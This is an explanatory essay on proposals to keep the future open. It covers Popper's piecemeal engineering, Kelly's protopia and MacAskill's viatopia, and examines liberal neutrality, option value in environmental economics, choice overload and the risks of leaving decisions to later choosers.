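# Hidden assumptions behind preserving option value and open-ended growth

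## Proposals to keep the future open, and what it would mean for them to be neutral

A process view of the future recommends a way of proceeding rather than an end state. Its proponents want society to fix its worst problems, improve a little each year, keep its options open, grow richer, and let later generations decide what all this is for. Political philosophers have defended versions of this view since at least the 1940s. Writers on technology have written popular versions, and some recent ones concern society after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.

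Keeping the future open appeals to people largely because writers have been describing ideal societies since Plato's *Republic*, and many of those societies now look unpleasant or worse. The philosopher Karl Popper read the *Republic* as a plan for a society with rigid classes, censorship and central planning (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) argues that members of every generation were confident they knew what a perfect society would look like, that their descendants found the errors obvious, and that the present generation should expect the same.

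If that induction holds, a process is the modest choice. It also looks like a neutral default that people can accept before they settle what a good future is. A monk and a property developer, for example, could both accept it and argue about ends later. It is easy to agree that the choice is modest, but whether it is neutral depends on what the proposals contain.

### Piecemeal engineering and protopia

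Popper set out his method, piecemeal social engineering, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism*. A reformer picks a concrete evil such as unemployment, creates or redesigns one institution to deal with it, watches the results and adjusts. Reforms are kept small so that people can learn from them. When planners remodel a whole society at once, so much changes together that nobody can tell which measure caused which result. Such planners also need enormous power, and rulers with that much power tend to suppress criticism, so they can't learn from complaints what is going wrong.

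Popper specified which problems public policy should address first. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave priority to human misery because a suffering person's need is a direct moral appeal, and there is no similar call to make a contented person happier. He also allowed politicians to have ideals. In a passage of *The Open Society* that leontrolski reproduces in *popper reality*, he writes that the piecemeal politician "may or may not have a blueprint of society before his mind", but he must fight the greatest and most urgent evils and not ask the living to suffer for a distant perfection.

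Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, coined the word "protopia" in 2011 for a future that gets slightly better each year, by a compounding one or two per cent, he suggests. In any given year the world may be 49 per cent bad and 51 per cent good, a difference that people notice only when they look back. Problems do not dwindle in a protopia, because improvements bring new ones. Ships brought shipwrecks and cheap food brought obesity, and Kelly expects AI, which he regards as the most powerful invention so far, to bring the largest problems yet. He still sees progress in this cycle because each turn gives people a few more choices, such as ways to earn a living, places to live and tools to suit their talents. Three hundred years ago most people could only be a farmer or a farmer's wife, or perhaps a blacksmith or a baker. He advises expanding the good by "increasing options at every turn",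 as investment in science does, whereas war reduces them.

MacAskill treats piecemeal engineering and protopia as the same idea. They share a method, but they measure success differently. If an invention created a hundred new occupations for educated people and left the poorest as they were, Kelly could count that as a gain, while Popper's reformer would see no progress on the most important task.

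### The long reflection and viatopia

MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord earlier promoted the "long reflection", which MacAskill describes as a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be. He no longer insists that the reflection be long, because with superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain) it might take little calendar time.

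Viatopia, which MacAskill introduced in January 2026, is the more general concept. It is an intermediate state of society that is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody can yet describe that future. The name means "by way of this place". MacAskill compares society to travellers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around. The long reflection is one candidate for viatopia. Another he mentions is the political philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue different visions, members may leave, and no community may impose its vision on the rest.

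A footnote makes the definition exact. Take all the ways the future could go, as a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would judge them today, and rank them from worst to best. The outcome at the 99.99th percentile is a "best feasible" outcome, so the observer would give odds of only one in ten thousand to anything better. Call its value V\*. A society S is a viatopia if

E[V | S] ≥ 0.5 × V\*

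that is, if the expected value of the future, given that society, is at least half the value of having a best feasible outcome for certain. Some invented numbers show how the test works. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill describes a near-best future as one at least 90 per cent as good as the future people could have. Let a society have a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 0.9V\* and a 40 per cent chance of one worth nothing. Its expected value is 0.54V\*, and it qualifies. If the bad branch contains enough suffering to be worth −0.2V\*, the total drops to 0.46V\* and the society fails.

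Some moral views do not allow sums of this kind. MacAskill suggests a different test for them, which requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. A society with a 40 per cent chance of a worthless future would presumably fail this test, although it passes the first.

The inequality has no term for options, so a society that had closed off every alternative would still satisfy it if it was certain to reach a future worth 0.6V\*. (MacAskill defines an outcome as the whole history of a society, so anyone who thinks a bad process spoils a good result can assign such a future a lower value.) The formula also doesn't specify what V measures, so two people with different ideas of a good future can apply it correctly to the same society and reach opposite conclusions.

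The content comes from two provisional lists. One adapts John Rawls's "primary goods", the things that rational people want whatever else they want, to whole societies. MacAskill's societal primary goods, as Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the version on the publisher's own site, sets them out, are:

- material abundance
- advanced science and technology
- enough coordination to prevent war and other contests that cost the parties more than they win
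- the means to profit from trade
- a very small risk of catastrophe

The other list concerns steering. It starts with "preserving optionality", which means keeping a wide variety of futures possible. It then adds people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values, collective deliberation in which better arguments win over time, decision procedures that help people realise what they value, and enough stability that these structures are not easily overturned.

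### What early readers objected to

In the comments under MacAskill's essay, David Mathers pointed out that it doesn't mention concentration of power or wealth. This matters because a society could have everything on the first list while a handful of people controlled it. In the same comments, a reader called Simon proposed competitive markets, with taxes to correct their failures, as a route to viatopia. Ord replied that the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics guarantees only Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. A great outcome for one person and misery for eight billion can meet that standard. Simon agreed that redistribution is also necessary.

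In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill fills much of the gap, calling himself "very pro distribution of power". He thinks any single ruler would probably hold the wrong moral view even after reflection, that people who reach supreme power tend to be worse than average, and that a ruler without equals is less often prompted to rethink their views. He reports that many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrating power so that fewer actors could cause a catastrophe. People who share most of his concerns therefore already disagree about this feature of the waystation.

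That dispute lends some support to Mathers's other objection. He asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's travellers know they want a view from the hilltop and would recognise a good one, but it is less clear that people would recognise a society whose "better arguments" were winning. Wei Dai, another commenter, argued that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thought that a way out would need at least a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough for everyone to accept. A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted that any "we" could hold such a discussion. In MacAskill's favour, some items on the list are easier to describe than any utopia, and almost nobody needs a theory of the good life to prefer a low risk of nuclear war. The difficulty is concentrated in the items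 about reflection and deliberation, which are the ones meant to guide society.

Simon also asked where protopians and viatopians would act differently. MacAskill's example in the interview is a choice between reaching advanced AI sooner, to cure diseases, and going slower, to reduce the risk of a catastrophe or of lock-in (a state of affairs that later becomes impossible or prohibitively hard to change). He says protopians have no way to rank one problem above another. This is not quite fair to Popper, who ranked problems by misery and urgency, or to Kelly, who warns that a catastrophe would interrupt the compounding and wants asteroid tracking and nuclear monitoring to prevent one. The two views differ more clearly over lock-in without a catastrophe. Under a permanent, prosperous autocracy, incomes and health might improve by one per cent every year, and a protopian who looked only at the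 annual figures would see nothing wrong.

Another of the newsletter's readers wanted more openness than MacAskill offers. This reader proposed viatopia "all the way down", meaning a society that never gives a final answer about how to live, even after aeons. This would make permanent what MacAskill treats as a waystation to somewhere else, so anyone who thinks that a good life or a good society can reach completion would have reason to refuse it.

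### Three senses of neutrality

In a footnote, MacAskill compares protopianism to liberal neutrality, the doctrine that the state should have no view on the moral good. He says viatopia is compatible with many ultimate visions of a good society. Political philosophers have argued for decades about what such a claim could mean. Alan Patten's 2012 article *Liberal Neutrality* separates three senses in which a policy can be neutral between "conceptions of the good", which are people's or groups' ideas of what makes a life worthwhile. Each sense concerns a different part of the policy.

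- **Neutrality of aim.** The state violates it by adopting a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful.
- **Neutrality of justification.** The state violates it when its fundamental reason for a policy includes a judgement about the value of some conception of the good.
- **Neutrality of effect.** The state violates it when a policy in fact makes some conception more or less successful, compared with a suitable baseline, and no other policy offsets the difference for its rivals.

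A policy can have a partisan aim and a neutral justification, as when a government tries to fill the churches only because it believes churchgoers commit fewer crimes. Effects on a conception's popularity (how many people hold it) also differ from effects on its realisability (how easily they can live by it).

Suppose four hundred people live in a valley and want their community to stay small. Their idea of a good life is a place where everyone knows everyone else and one meeting can settle common affairs. The national government builds a road to the valley and abolishes limits on building throughout the country, so that the next generation will have more choice about where to live. The policy passes the test of aim because officials do not want to discourage small communities, and it passes the test of justification because they do not judge village life to be worth less than town life.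 Ten years later, six thousand people live in the valley. The original families still hold their ideal, so it is no less popular, but they can no longer live by it there. The right to leave that Nozick's scheme guarantees is little help to them, because they wanted to stay.

A permanent ban on building would fail the same test, since it would frustrate people who want towns. Patten thinks that virtually every policy fails neutrality of effect, even the basic liberties, because freedom of religion and association makes it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to keep their members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* observes that defenders of state neutrality generally mention this sense only to set it aside. The philosopher Steven Wall has argued that they do so too quickly. Patten prefers a fourth sense, neutrality of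 treatment, which requires the state to be equally accommodating to rival conceptions whatever the results. The building policy arguably meets even that standard, since it gives everybody the same permission. But Patten also allows for an "evenhanded" approach, in which the state helps each group in a comparable way suited to its aims. Giving villages the power to cap their own size might count as such help.

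A government can often accept that a law affects people unequally, because those who lose out can campaign for a different law or try again elsewhere. People who lose out from a proposal about the course of a whole civilisation have much less opportunity to do either. If growth or expansion makes a way of life impossible everywhere, the fact that nobody intended this doesn't help its adherents.

The reasons for neutrality also cannot be fully neutral themselves. Waldron (1998), in *Neutrality, Political*, points out that a principle of neutrality based on values such as equality or autonomy cannot be neutral about all values. Patten accepts this for his own theory, which is based on giving people a fair opportunity to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold. The process views also depend on particular values. Popper gives priority to reducing misery, Kelly prizes choice, and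 MacAskill counts abundance and technology among the things that would benefit a society whatever its members want. Each of these commitments may be right, but someone with other values is entitled to an argument for it.

### The assumptions

The general recommendation to keep options open, grow and let others decide later depends on eight assumptions, though none of these authors has to hold all of them. A "future chooser" is whoever will decide later, whether one's later self, a later generation, an institution or an AI system.

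1. Options are good to have.
2. People can safely trust other choosers to hold those options.
3. Future choosers will judge better than present ones.
4. Small gains add up to a large one.
5. Wealth is useful whatever one's aims are.
6. Expansion, including expansion into space, keeps options open.
7. A larger civilisation is better than a smaller one.
8. A good future needs no limit and no end.

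## How an open option gains value, and when more options are worse

The claim that options are good to have is easiest to defend for one person whose aims stay the same. Economists worked out this case in the 1960s and 1970s. Option value, in the broad sense, is what keeping a choice open is worth beyond the value of the outcome one now expects to choose. Most of these economists used the idea to argue against building in parks, in forests and along rivers.

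### A reason not to build

Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, imagined a private park with unique trees, like those of Sequoia National Park in California. The owner charges each visitor the most they would pay but still loses money, and so has reason to close the park. But some people who have never visited might want to go one day, and would pay a little now to keep that possibility. The owner can't collect this money, because each of them can leave it to the others to save the park. A public subsidy could therefore be efficient if ticket sales and these uncollected sums together covered the costs, as Reiling and Anderson (1980) explain in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*. Weisbrod applied the same reasoning to hospitals and city transport, so his argument does not favour nature as such. Reiling and Anderson ask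 whether the output of a development project might have an option value too.

John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, used the idea to argue against development. In 1958 he and Otto Eckstein had compared plans for dams in Hells Canyon, on the Snake River in the north-western United States. According to Banzhaf's *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (2016), they counted electricity, flood control and navigation, but treated the beauty of the wild canyon as outside economic efficiency. Krutilla changed his mind in *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967), where he counted the loss of a wild place as a cost of building. He also pointed out that since development can't be undone, preserving a landscape keeps both choices open.

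That same year, the Supreme Court ordered the Federal Power Commission to consider whether any further dam in the canyon was in the public interest. Krutilla gave evidence, and in 1972 he published a calculation with Anthony Fisher and Charles Cicchetti showing that an initial preservation value of $52,000 to $147,000 a year was enough to outweigh the dam. They thought the canyon's recreational value alone was far higher. The result depends partly on their forecast that technology would keep making substitutes for the dam's output cheaper but would not produce substitutes for canyons.

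Kenneth Arrow and Fisher formalized the argument mathematically in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry did the same that year. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the damaging activity to some extent. In environmental economics, option value thus began as a reason to limit growth. MacAskill wants a society to have both preserved options and material abundance, and Kelly expects progress to supply the options. They may be right, but economists formalized the concept for cases in which preserving more options means accepting less abundance.

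### What waiting is worth

Suppose an official can develop a valley this year, or leave it alone and decide next year. Developing it now earns an immediate 10 that developing it later would not. After that, the development will either earn a further 20 or lose 30, with equal probability. Everyone will know which by next year, but the development can't be undone.

- **Develop now:** 10 + ½ × 20 + ½ × (−30) = 5
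- **Never develop:** 0
- **Wait, then develop only if the news is good:** ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10

An official who compares only "now" with "never" will develop, and will do worse on average than one who waits.

Quasi-option value is the part of option value that comes from learning something before an irreversible decision. Let V be what the later development is worth compared with leaving the valley alone. Then

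quasi-option value = E[max(0, V)] − max(0, E[V])

where E means the average weighted by probability and max means the larger of the two numbers. In the first term the official sees V and then chooses. In the second the official must settle next year's plan in advance, on the average alone. For the valley this gives 10 − max(0, −5) = 10. The value can't be negative, since an official who learns V is free to ignore it. It also grows with the spread of outcomes. If the valley were worth either +40 or −50, the average would still be −5, but the quasi-option value would double to 20, because the official who waits never suffers the larger loss. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that none of this requires a dislike of risk.

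A large quasi-option value does not by itself justify waiting. If the early payment were 16, developing now would yield 11 and waiting would still yield 10, so the official should develop now, even though the quasi-option value remains 10. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the full rule. The official should wait if the quasi-option value, plus the value of being able to develop later without any news, exceeds the gain from developing now rather than never. In the valley, being able to develop later without news is worth zero, because nobody would develop next year at an expected loss of 5. With the original payment, the official should therefore wait, because the quasi-option value of 10 exceeds the gain of 5 from developing now.

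Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined a different measure, the "real option", in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). It is the best result available when the decision maker can wait and learn, minus the best result when the choice is now or never. For the valley, that is 10 − 5 = 5, or zero if the early payment is 16. Waiting is better whenever the number is positive. Fisher argued that the two measures are formally equivalent, but Traeger rejects this. Fisher's proof cancels terms that drop out only if the official would wait this year whether or not news is coming. In the valley, an official who expects no news develops at once, so the real option is 5 while the other measure is 10. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses "quasi-option value" for the measure that equals 5 here, so readers need to check which measure a writer means by an option's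 value.

The OECD also warns analysts not to add quasi-option value to the value of a forest's benefits, such as timber and clean water, because it is the gain from making a decision well and does not come from the forest itself. An option has this kind of value only if somebody will learn something and then act on it, which matters for anyone who treats options as a stock that a society should build up.

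Weisbrod's original concept differs from both measures. Suppose a woman has an even chance of wanting to visit his park next year, and a visit would be worth 40 more to her than the ticket costs. Her expected gain is 20. If she would pay 23 today for a guaranteed right to visit, the additional 3 is option value in his sense. She would pay more than 20 only if she disliked risk, as people who buy insurance do. Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman argued in 1971 that option value is always positive for such people, but Richard Schmalensee showed a year later that it can be negative. The woman pays for her right even if she turns out not to want it, so buying it is itself a gamble. Reiling and Anderson also cite Arrow and Robert Lind's argument that the cost of bearing a risk almost disappears when a government spreads it over many people, though that would not apply to a risk that strikes everybody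 at once. Still, quasi-option value is a better basis for a general recommendation to keep options open, because it does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

### What the result needs

The official gains by waiting because the example meets four conditions, and real choices often fail at least one.

The case for waiting is simpler when only one of the choices is irreversible, as with Yellowstone's geysers. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, point out that a government that protects the geysers can repeal the law if it ever needs the energy badly enough. If it taps them for power, the underground pressure eventually falls and Old Faithful stops for good. Climate policy is harder because waiting is also irreversible. The OECD notes that money committed to controlling emissions can't be recovered, but warming can't be reversed either, and it continues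 while governments wait for better science. In the valley example, suppose a delay carries a probability q that the site becomes unusable, so that nobody can develop it even if the news is good. Waiting is then worth 10 × (1 − q), and once q is above one half, the official should develop at once.

**Learning that comes without acting.** In the valley example, the official gets the news without having to act. If no news is coming, waiting is worth nothing and developing now is worth 5. Suppose instead that the official will get a forecast that is right with probability r, whether the truth is good or bad. Waiting for it is worth 25r − 15, or zero if that is negative, so waiting beats developing now only if the forecast is right more than 80% of the time. Sometimes the only way to learn is to try. If developing a tenth of the valley would reveal how the rest would turn out, the official could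 expect 0.5 from the trial and 9 from developing the rest only if the news is good, for a total of 9.5. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard conclusions need changing when planners can choose any level of development rather than all or nothing.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the gain from learning more exceeds the loss from delay. In Traeger's example, an investment costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Investing now is worth 1 on average. Waiting a period and investing only after good news is worth 1.5 on average, but a period later. If people value a benefit next period at less than two thirds of the same benefit today, they should invest now. The losses from waiting may also fall on the people least able to bear them. Fisher and Krutilla say that much tropical forest is cleared for subsistence farming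 and fuel wood, while most of the potential benefits of saving the species there would go to agriculture, industry and medicine in rich countries.

Waiting is worth 10 only if whoever decides next year wants what the official wants now. If that person would develop the valley whatever the news, waiting is worth −5, worse than a permanent ban. This problem can arise when one person's tastes or loyalties change, and it is larger when someone else makes the later decision.

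Economists have seldom measured how much this matters in practice. A study of Costa Rican forests by Erwin Bulte and colleagues (2002), as described by the OECD, found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. At Clear Lake in Iowa, researchers asked 158 people what they would pay for cleaner water now, and what they would pay if they could first spend a year learning more. The value people placed on being able to wait that year came to over 75 per cent of the total they would pay, though the figure is uncertain because the sample was small. Here the value of waiting counted against an environmental improvement, so the idea can slow any commitment that is hard to reverse, including environmental ones.

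### Whether a longer menu can be worse

An option has quasi-option value because of what someone will learn and do. People who recommend openness often go further and treat a larger set of options as better in itself, or at least never worse. According to Fisher and Krutilla, a central postulate of welfare economics is that more choice is a gain and less choice is a loss.

The economist David Kreps worked out what a person must be like for this to hold, in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). His subject is somebody who chooses a menu today and a dish later, as when booking a table for next week. The diner expects to order fish but prefers a restaurant that also serves steak. Kreps assumed that a menu is always at least as good as any shorter menu contained in it. He also assumed that if adding some dishes brings no benefit, adding them still brings none after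 the menu has grown in other ways. He proved that anyone with such preferences behaves as if they had in mind a list of tastes s that they might turn out to have, and rated each menu A by the sum

W(A) = Σₛ max U(x, s), taking the best dish x in A for each taste s

Suppose fish is worth 6 to the diner in one mood and 2 in another, while steak is worth 1 and 5. Summed over both moods, the fish restaurant scores 8, the steak restaurant scores 6, and one that serves both scores 6 + 5 = 11. It scores 3 more than the fish restaurant because, as in the valley example, the diner picks the best option after learning something, in this case their mood.

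Kreps assumed, rather than proved, that a longer menu is never worse. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer dropped this assumption in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). Their model allows a dieter to prefer a restaurant that serves no cake. If cake were on the menu, the dieter might order it, or might resist it and enjoy the evening less because of the effort. Either way, the shorter menu is better for the dieter, who may well know this in advance.

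A second difficulty is to say when one set of options is larger than another. Kelly needs an answer, because he measures progress by the choices people have. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu looked for one in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990). They laid down three conditions that seem harmless:

- Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, since neither gives a choice.
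- Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- If one set offers at least as much freedom as another, this remains true after the same new option joins both, and the reverse also holds.

The only ranking that satisfies all three conditions orders sets by how many options they contain. A set containing only a ranks equally with a set containing only b, so by the third condition {a, c} ranks equally with {b, c}. Repeating such steps shows that all sets of the same size rank equally, and by the second condition, larger sets rank higher.

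Counting gives trivial options full weight. If a commuter owns a blue car, the offer of an otherwise identical red car adds as much freedom by this measure as a new railway line would. Pattanaik and Xu discussed a similar case and traced the problem to the third condition, which ignores how alike two options are. Amartya Sen objected that counting also ignores quality, so three dreadful options come out equal to three splendid ones. Anyone who repairs the measure has to decide which differences between options matter and which options are worth having. Someone who recommends "more options" has therefore already taken a view about what is good in life. The villagers described earlier, who wanted their valley to stay small, lost one way of living and gained access to dozens of new jobs, which would count as an improvement by this measure.

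### Options that nobody asked for

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) that an unwanted option can harm a person even if they are free to decline it. Once people have a choice, others can blame them for what they choose or press them to choose in a particular way. For example, when a prenatal test for a disability exists, relatives may ask the parents of a child with that disability why they did not take it, a question parents did not face when nobody could know before birth.

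David Velleman took the argument further in *Against the Right to Die* (1992). A night cashier is safer if he can't open the safe and robbers know it, because they gain nothing by threatening him. Even a friendly offer removes an option, since someone invited to dinner can no longer stay at home without having refused. Velleman applied this to a legal right to euthanasia. A patient without the right stays alive by default and owes nobody a reason. Once the patient has the right, staying alive becomes a decision that they may feel bound to justify to the relatives who care for them. The patient might then reasonably choose to die, yet have been better off without the option. But a patient in unbearable pain loses a great deal if euthanasia is illegal, so the argument can't show that fewer options are better for everyone.

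An economist could reply that the invitation replaced one of the dinner guest's options, "stay at home without refusing", with two others, "refuse" and "accept". Because the new set lacks an option that the old one had, it does not count as larger, and the case does not contradict the rule that a larger set is never worse. But this reading makes the rule much less useful, since among people who make demands on one another, almost any new option removes an outcome like staying at home without refusing.

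A decision to wait can come under the same pressure. The official who leaves the valley open for development next year gives developers much more reason to lobby than a permanent ban would. Something like this happened with the American Wilderness Act of 1964, which allowed mineral exploration in protected areas for two decades. Fisher and Krutilla report that as the period neared its end in 1983, extractive industries took an intense interest in entering the areas, and there was a vigorous campaign to remove the time limit. The formula for quasi-option value leaves out the resources needed to defend an open option.

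### Experiments on choice overload

Psychologists have tested whether people do worse with more options even when nobody puts pressure on them. In the best-known experiment, from Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper's *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop offered either 24 jams or 6. Of the 242 customers who passed the large display, 60 per cent stopped, compared with 40 per cent of the 260 who passed the small one. But only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the large display bought a jar, compared with 30 per cent at the small one. The large display may have drawn in more people who were merely curious, but this could explain only part of the difference, because 31 of all the customers who passed the small display bought jam and only 4 of those who passed the large one did. Iyengar and Lepper also offered students an optional essay for extra credit,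 and 74 per cent handed one in when they had 6 topics to choose from, compared with 60 per cent when they had 30.

Later experiments did not reliably repeat these results. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants, in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010). The average effect of a larger choice was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. But the results varied a great deal, and people did better with more options in some experiments and worse in others.

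Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman tried to explain the variation in *Choice Overload* (2015), using 99 results from 7,202 participants. They found that larger assortments do harm when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult (because of time pressure, for example), when people don't know what they prefer, and when they have to buy something rather than just browse. The two meta-analyses are compatible because an effect that appears under some conditions and reverses under others can average out to nothing. Nearly all of this evidence concerns one person choosing among similar products within a few minutes, whereas a society has years to compare its options and can divide the work among many people. But people who want to keep the future open because they can't yet say what it is for do meet one of the conditions, since they don't know what they prefer.

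Outside rich consumer markets, too little choice may be a more common problem than too much. Elena Reutskaja and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 7,000 people in six countries about their experience of choosing. Outside the United States, people more often reported too few options than too many, and those who felt deprived of choice were less satisfied than those who felt overloaded. These are self-reports, not experimental results, but they support Kelly's belief that more choice would still benefit much of the world.

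## When someone else will hold the option

Waiting helps in the valley only if whoever decides next year shares the official's aims. Someone who recommends keeping the whole future open can't assume that. The problem arises even within a single life, because anyone who puts off a choice leaves it to their later self, whose aims may differ.

### One's own later self

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best possible plan today will stick to it if everything turns out as they expected. He found that they generally won't, because of how people discount the future. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason matters equally to them whenever they think about it. But they may also value the champagne less because September is far away, in which case they will value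 it more as the date approaches.

Suppose a man gives full weight to anything that happens this year and half weight to anything later. In 2029 he compares a holiday worth 10 in 2030 with one worth 15 in 2031. They count for 5 and 7.5, so he plans to wait for the later one. In 2030 the earlier holiday counts for 10 and the later one still for 7.5, so he takes the earlier one, even though he has learned nothing new. In Strotz's model, people are sure to avoid such reversals only if the weight they give a benefit falls by the same proportion with each further year of delay. If the weight fell by 10 per cent a year, he would prefer the later holiday in both years.

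A man who knows this about himself can respond in two ways. He can bind his later self, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, a scene that opens Strotz's paper. Strotz calls this precommitment. His examples include people who joined Christmas savings clubs that paid poor interest, and his own choice to take his nine-month salary in twelve instalments, forgoing the interest he could have earned. Alternatively, the man can accept that his later self will disobey, and so choose the best plan that he will actually carry out.

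Strotz was puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often. He thought this was because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities will come up, so they also give things up to keep options open. The same person can therefore have good reasons to preserve some options and eliminate others.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that negotiators can gain by giving up the power to make concessions, provided the other side can see that they have done so. In later essays he treated a smoker's struggle to quit as a similar contest between two selves who want different things.

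If the two selves do want different things, an outsider can't simply say that the man is better off without the option, because one self has gained and the other has lost. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), which allowed for the dieter who avoids restaurants with cake, gets round this by keeping the person's preferences fixed. A menu A is worth

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

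where x and y are dishes on the menu, u measures how good a dish is when nothing else is available, and v measures how tempting it is. Say a vegetarian meal has u = 10 and v = 0, and a hamburger has u = 4 and v = 5. A restaurant that serves only the vegetarian meal is worth 10 to the diner. If it serves both, she still orders the vegetarian meal, since 10 beats 4 + 5, but the evening is worth only 10 − 5 = 5 because resisting took effort. If the hamburger's v rises to 8, she orders it and the menu is worth 4.

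The exact sums depend on assuming that only the most tempting dish matters. *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, a later paper, argues that the axiom behind this assumption excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves mention one in which temptations accumulate and two menus combined are worse than either alone.

### The young Russian and the old one

Changed convictions are a harder case than a craving, because a craving passes and the diner can be glad the next morning that she resisted it. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagined a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise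 never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

Parfit compares this with a smoker who asks a friend to refuse him cigarettes whatever he says later. The friend can ignore the later begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. But the Russian in middle age may be thinking clearly and have changed his mind, and people normally believe that anyone of sound mind can release another person from a promise made to him. His wife can refuse him only if she believes she made the promise to somebody else, the young man she married. Parfit finds her belief understandable. On the view he explores, a person's identity over time consists largely in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker, like those between medieval and modern England.

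Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out that the argument also works against the young man. If a person's earlier and later selves are so distinct that the older one can't release the wife from her promise, then the younger one has given away land that would have belonged to someone else. Parfit holds that one self can't bind another by a promise. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife too, so her promise may have weakened. Beck also notes that the older man still has many of the younger one's memories and traits, which may give him some right to release her.

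The case also applies to politics because Parfit compares successive selves with successive generations. He remarks that most people don't think their commitments bind their children. Strotz had made a similar point in economics. He called a person over time "an infinity of individuals" and asked at which date the maker of an irrevocable trust should have the last word. He suggested letting people decide today how to divide their spending over the rest of their lives, with the plan starting a couple of years from now so that no immediate pleasure distorts the choice.

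A constitution that stops a government from acting in a panic is like the arrangement with the cigarettes, since later citizens may be grateful for it, but one that stops a calm majority from acting on new values is like the Russian's document. The peasants in his case need the land just as much after he changes his mind. Someone who restricts later choosers may be protecting people who will have no say in their decisions.

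### A successor who is right some of the time

In the valley, next year's development will earn 20 or lose 30 with equal probability, and a permanent ban is worth 0. Now let a successor read the news and decide in the official's place. Suppose that, whether the news is good or bad, the successor does what the official would have wanted with probability q. The option is then worth

½ × 20 × q − ½ × 30 × (1 − q) = 25q − 15

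This gives the same 10 as before when q = 1. The option is worth nothing at q = 0.6, and below that the official should prefer a permanent ban. If the successor decides by tossing a coin (q = 0.5), the value is −2.5. An official who could also develop the valley immediately, for an average gain of 5, should leave the decision to the successor only if q is above 0.8.

The same expression came up earlier for an official who waits for an imperfect forecast. The value never fell below zero in that case, because the official could ignore a forecast that was too poor to use. It can fall below zero here, because nobody can ignore a successor who holds the power to decide.

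Successors are unlikely to be equally reliable in every situation. Let g be the probability that they act as the official would want when development would be good, and let b be the probability that they do so when it would be bad. Then the option is worth 10g − 15(1 − b).

| Successor | g | b | Average of g and b | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable either way | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | +1.25 |
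| Too eager to build | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | −0.5 |
| Too reluctant to build | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 | +3 |

All three successors are right equally often, yet the official should leave the valley to two of them but not to the eager one, because a wrong refusal forgoes 20 while a wrong development loses 30. The gap between these two errors widens as the possible loss grows. If the bad outcome were −300, even a successor who never missed a good development would have to refuse more than 93 per cent of the bad ones for the option to be worth having. The official's decision should therefore depend on how the successor behaves in the bad cases, which an estimate of average reliability can obscure.

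There is also reason to expect reliability to be lowest in those cases. Suppose development would be harmful because a careless company would carry it out, and the company is strong enough to have bought the council that decides. The same company that makes the project harmful also gets it approved. The official therefore can't treat the quality of the outcome and the quality of the chooser as independent.

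### Surviving so that descendants can decide

Some philosophers have used option value to argue that humanity should ensure its survival even if nobody yet knows whether its future will be good. Nobody can reconsider after extinction, but if humanity survives, descendants who know more can decide whether to settle space, or whether to continue at all. Nick Bostrom gave a version of this argument in 2013, and MacAskill gave another in 2014, writing that a surviving humanity could always let itself die out later or, more realistically, reduce its population. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from Siebe Rozendal's master's thesis, quotes both versions and argues against them.

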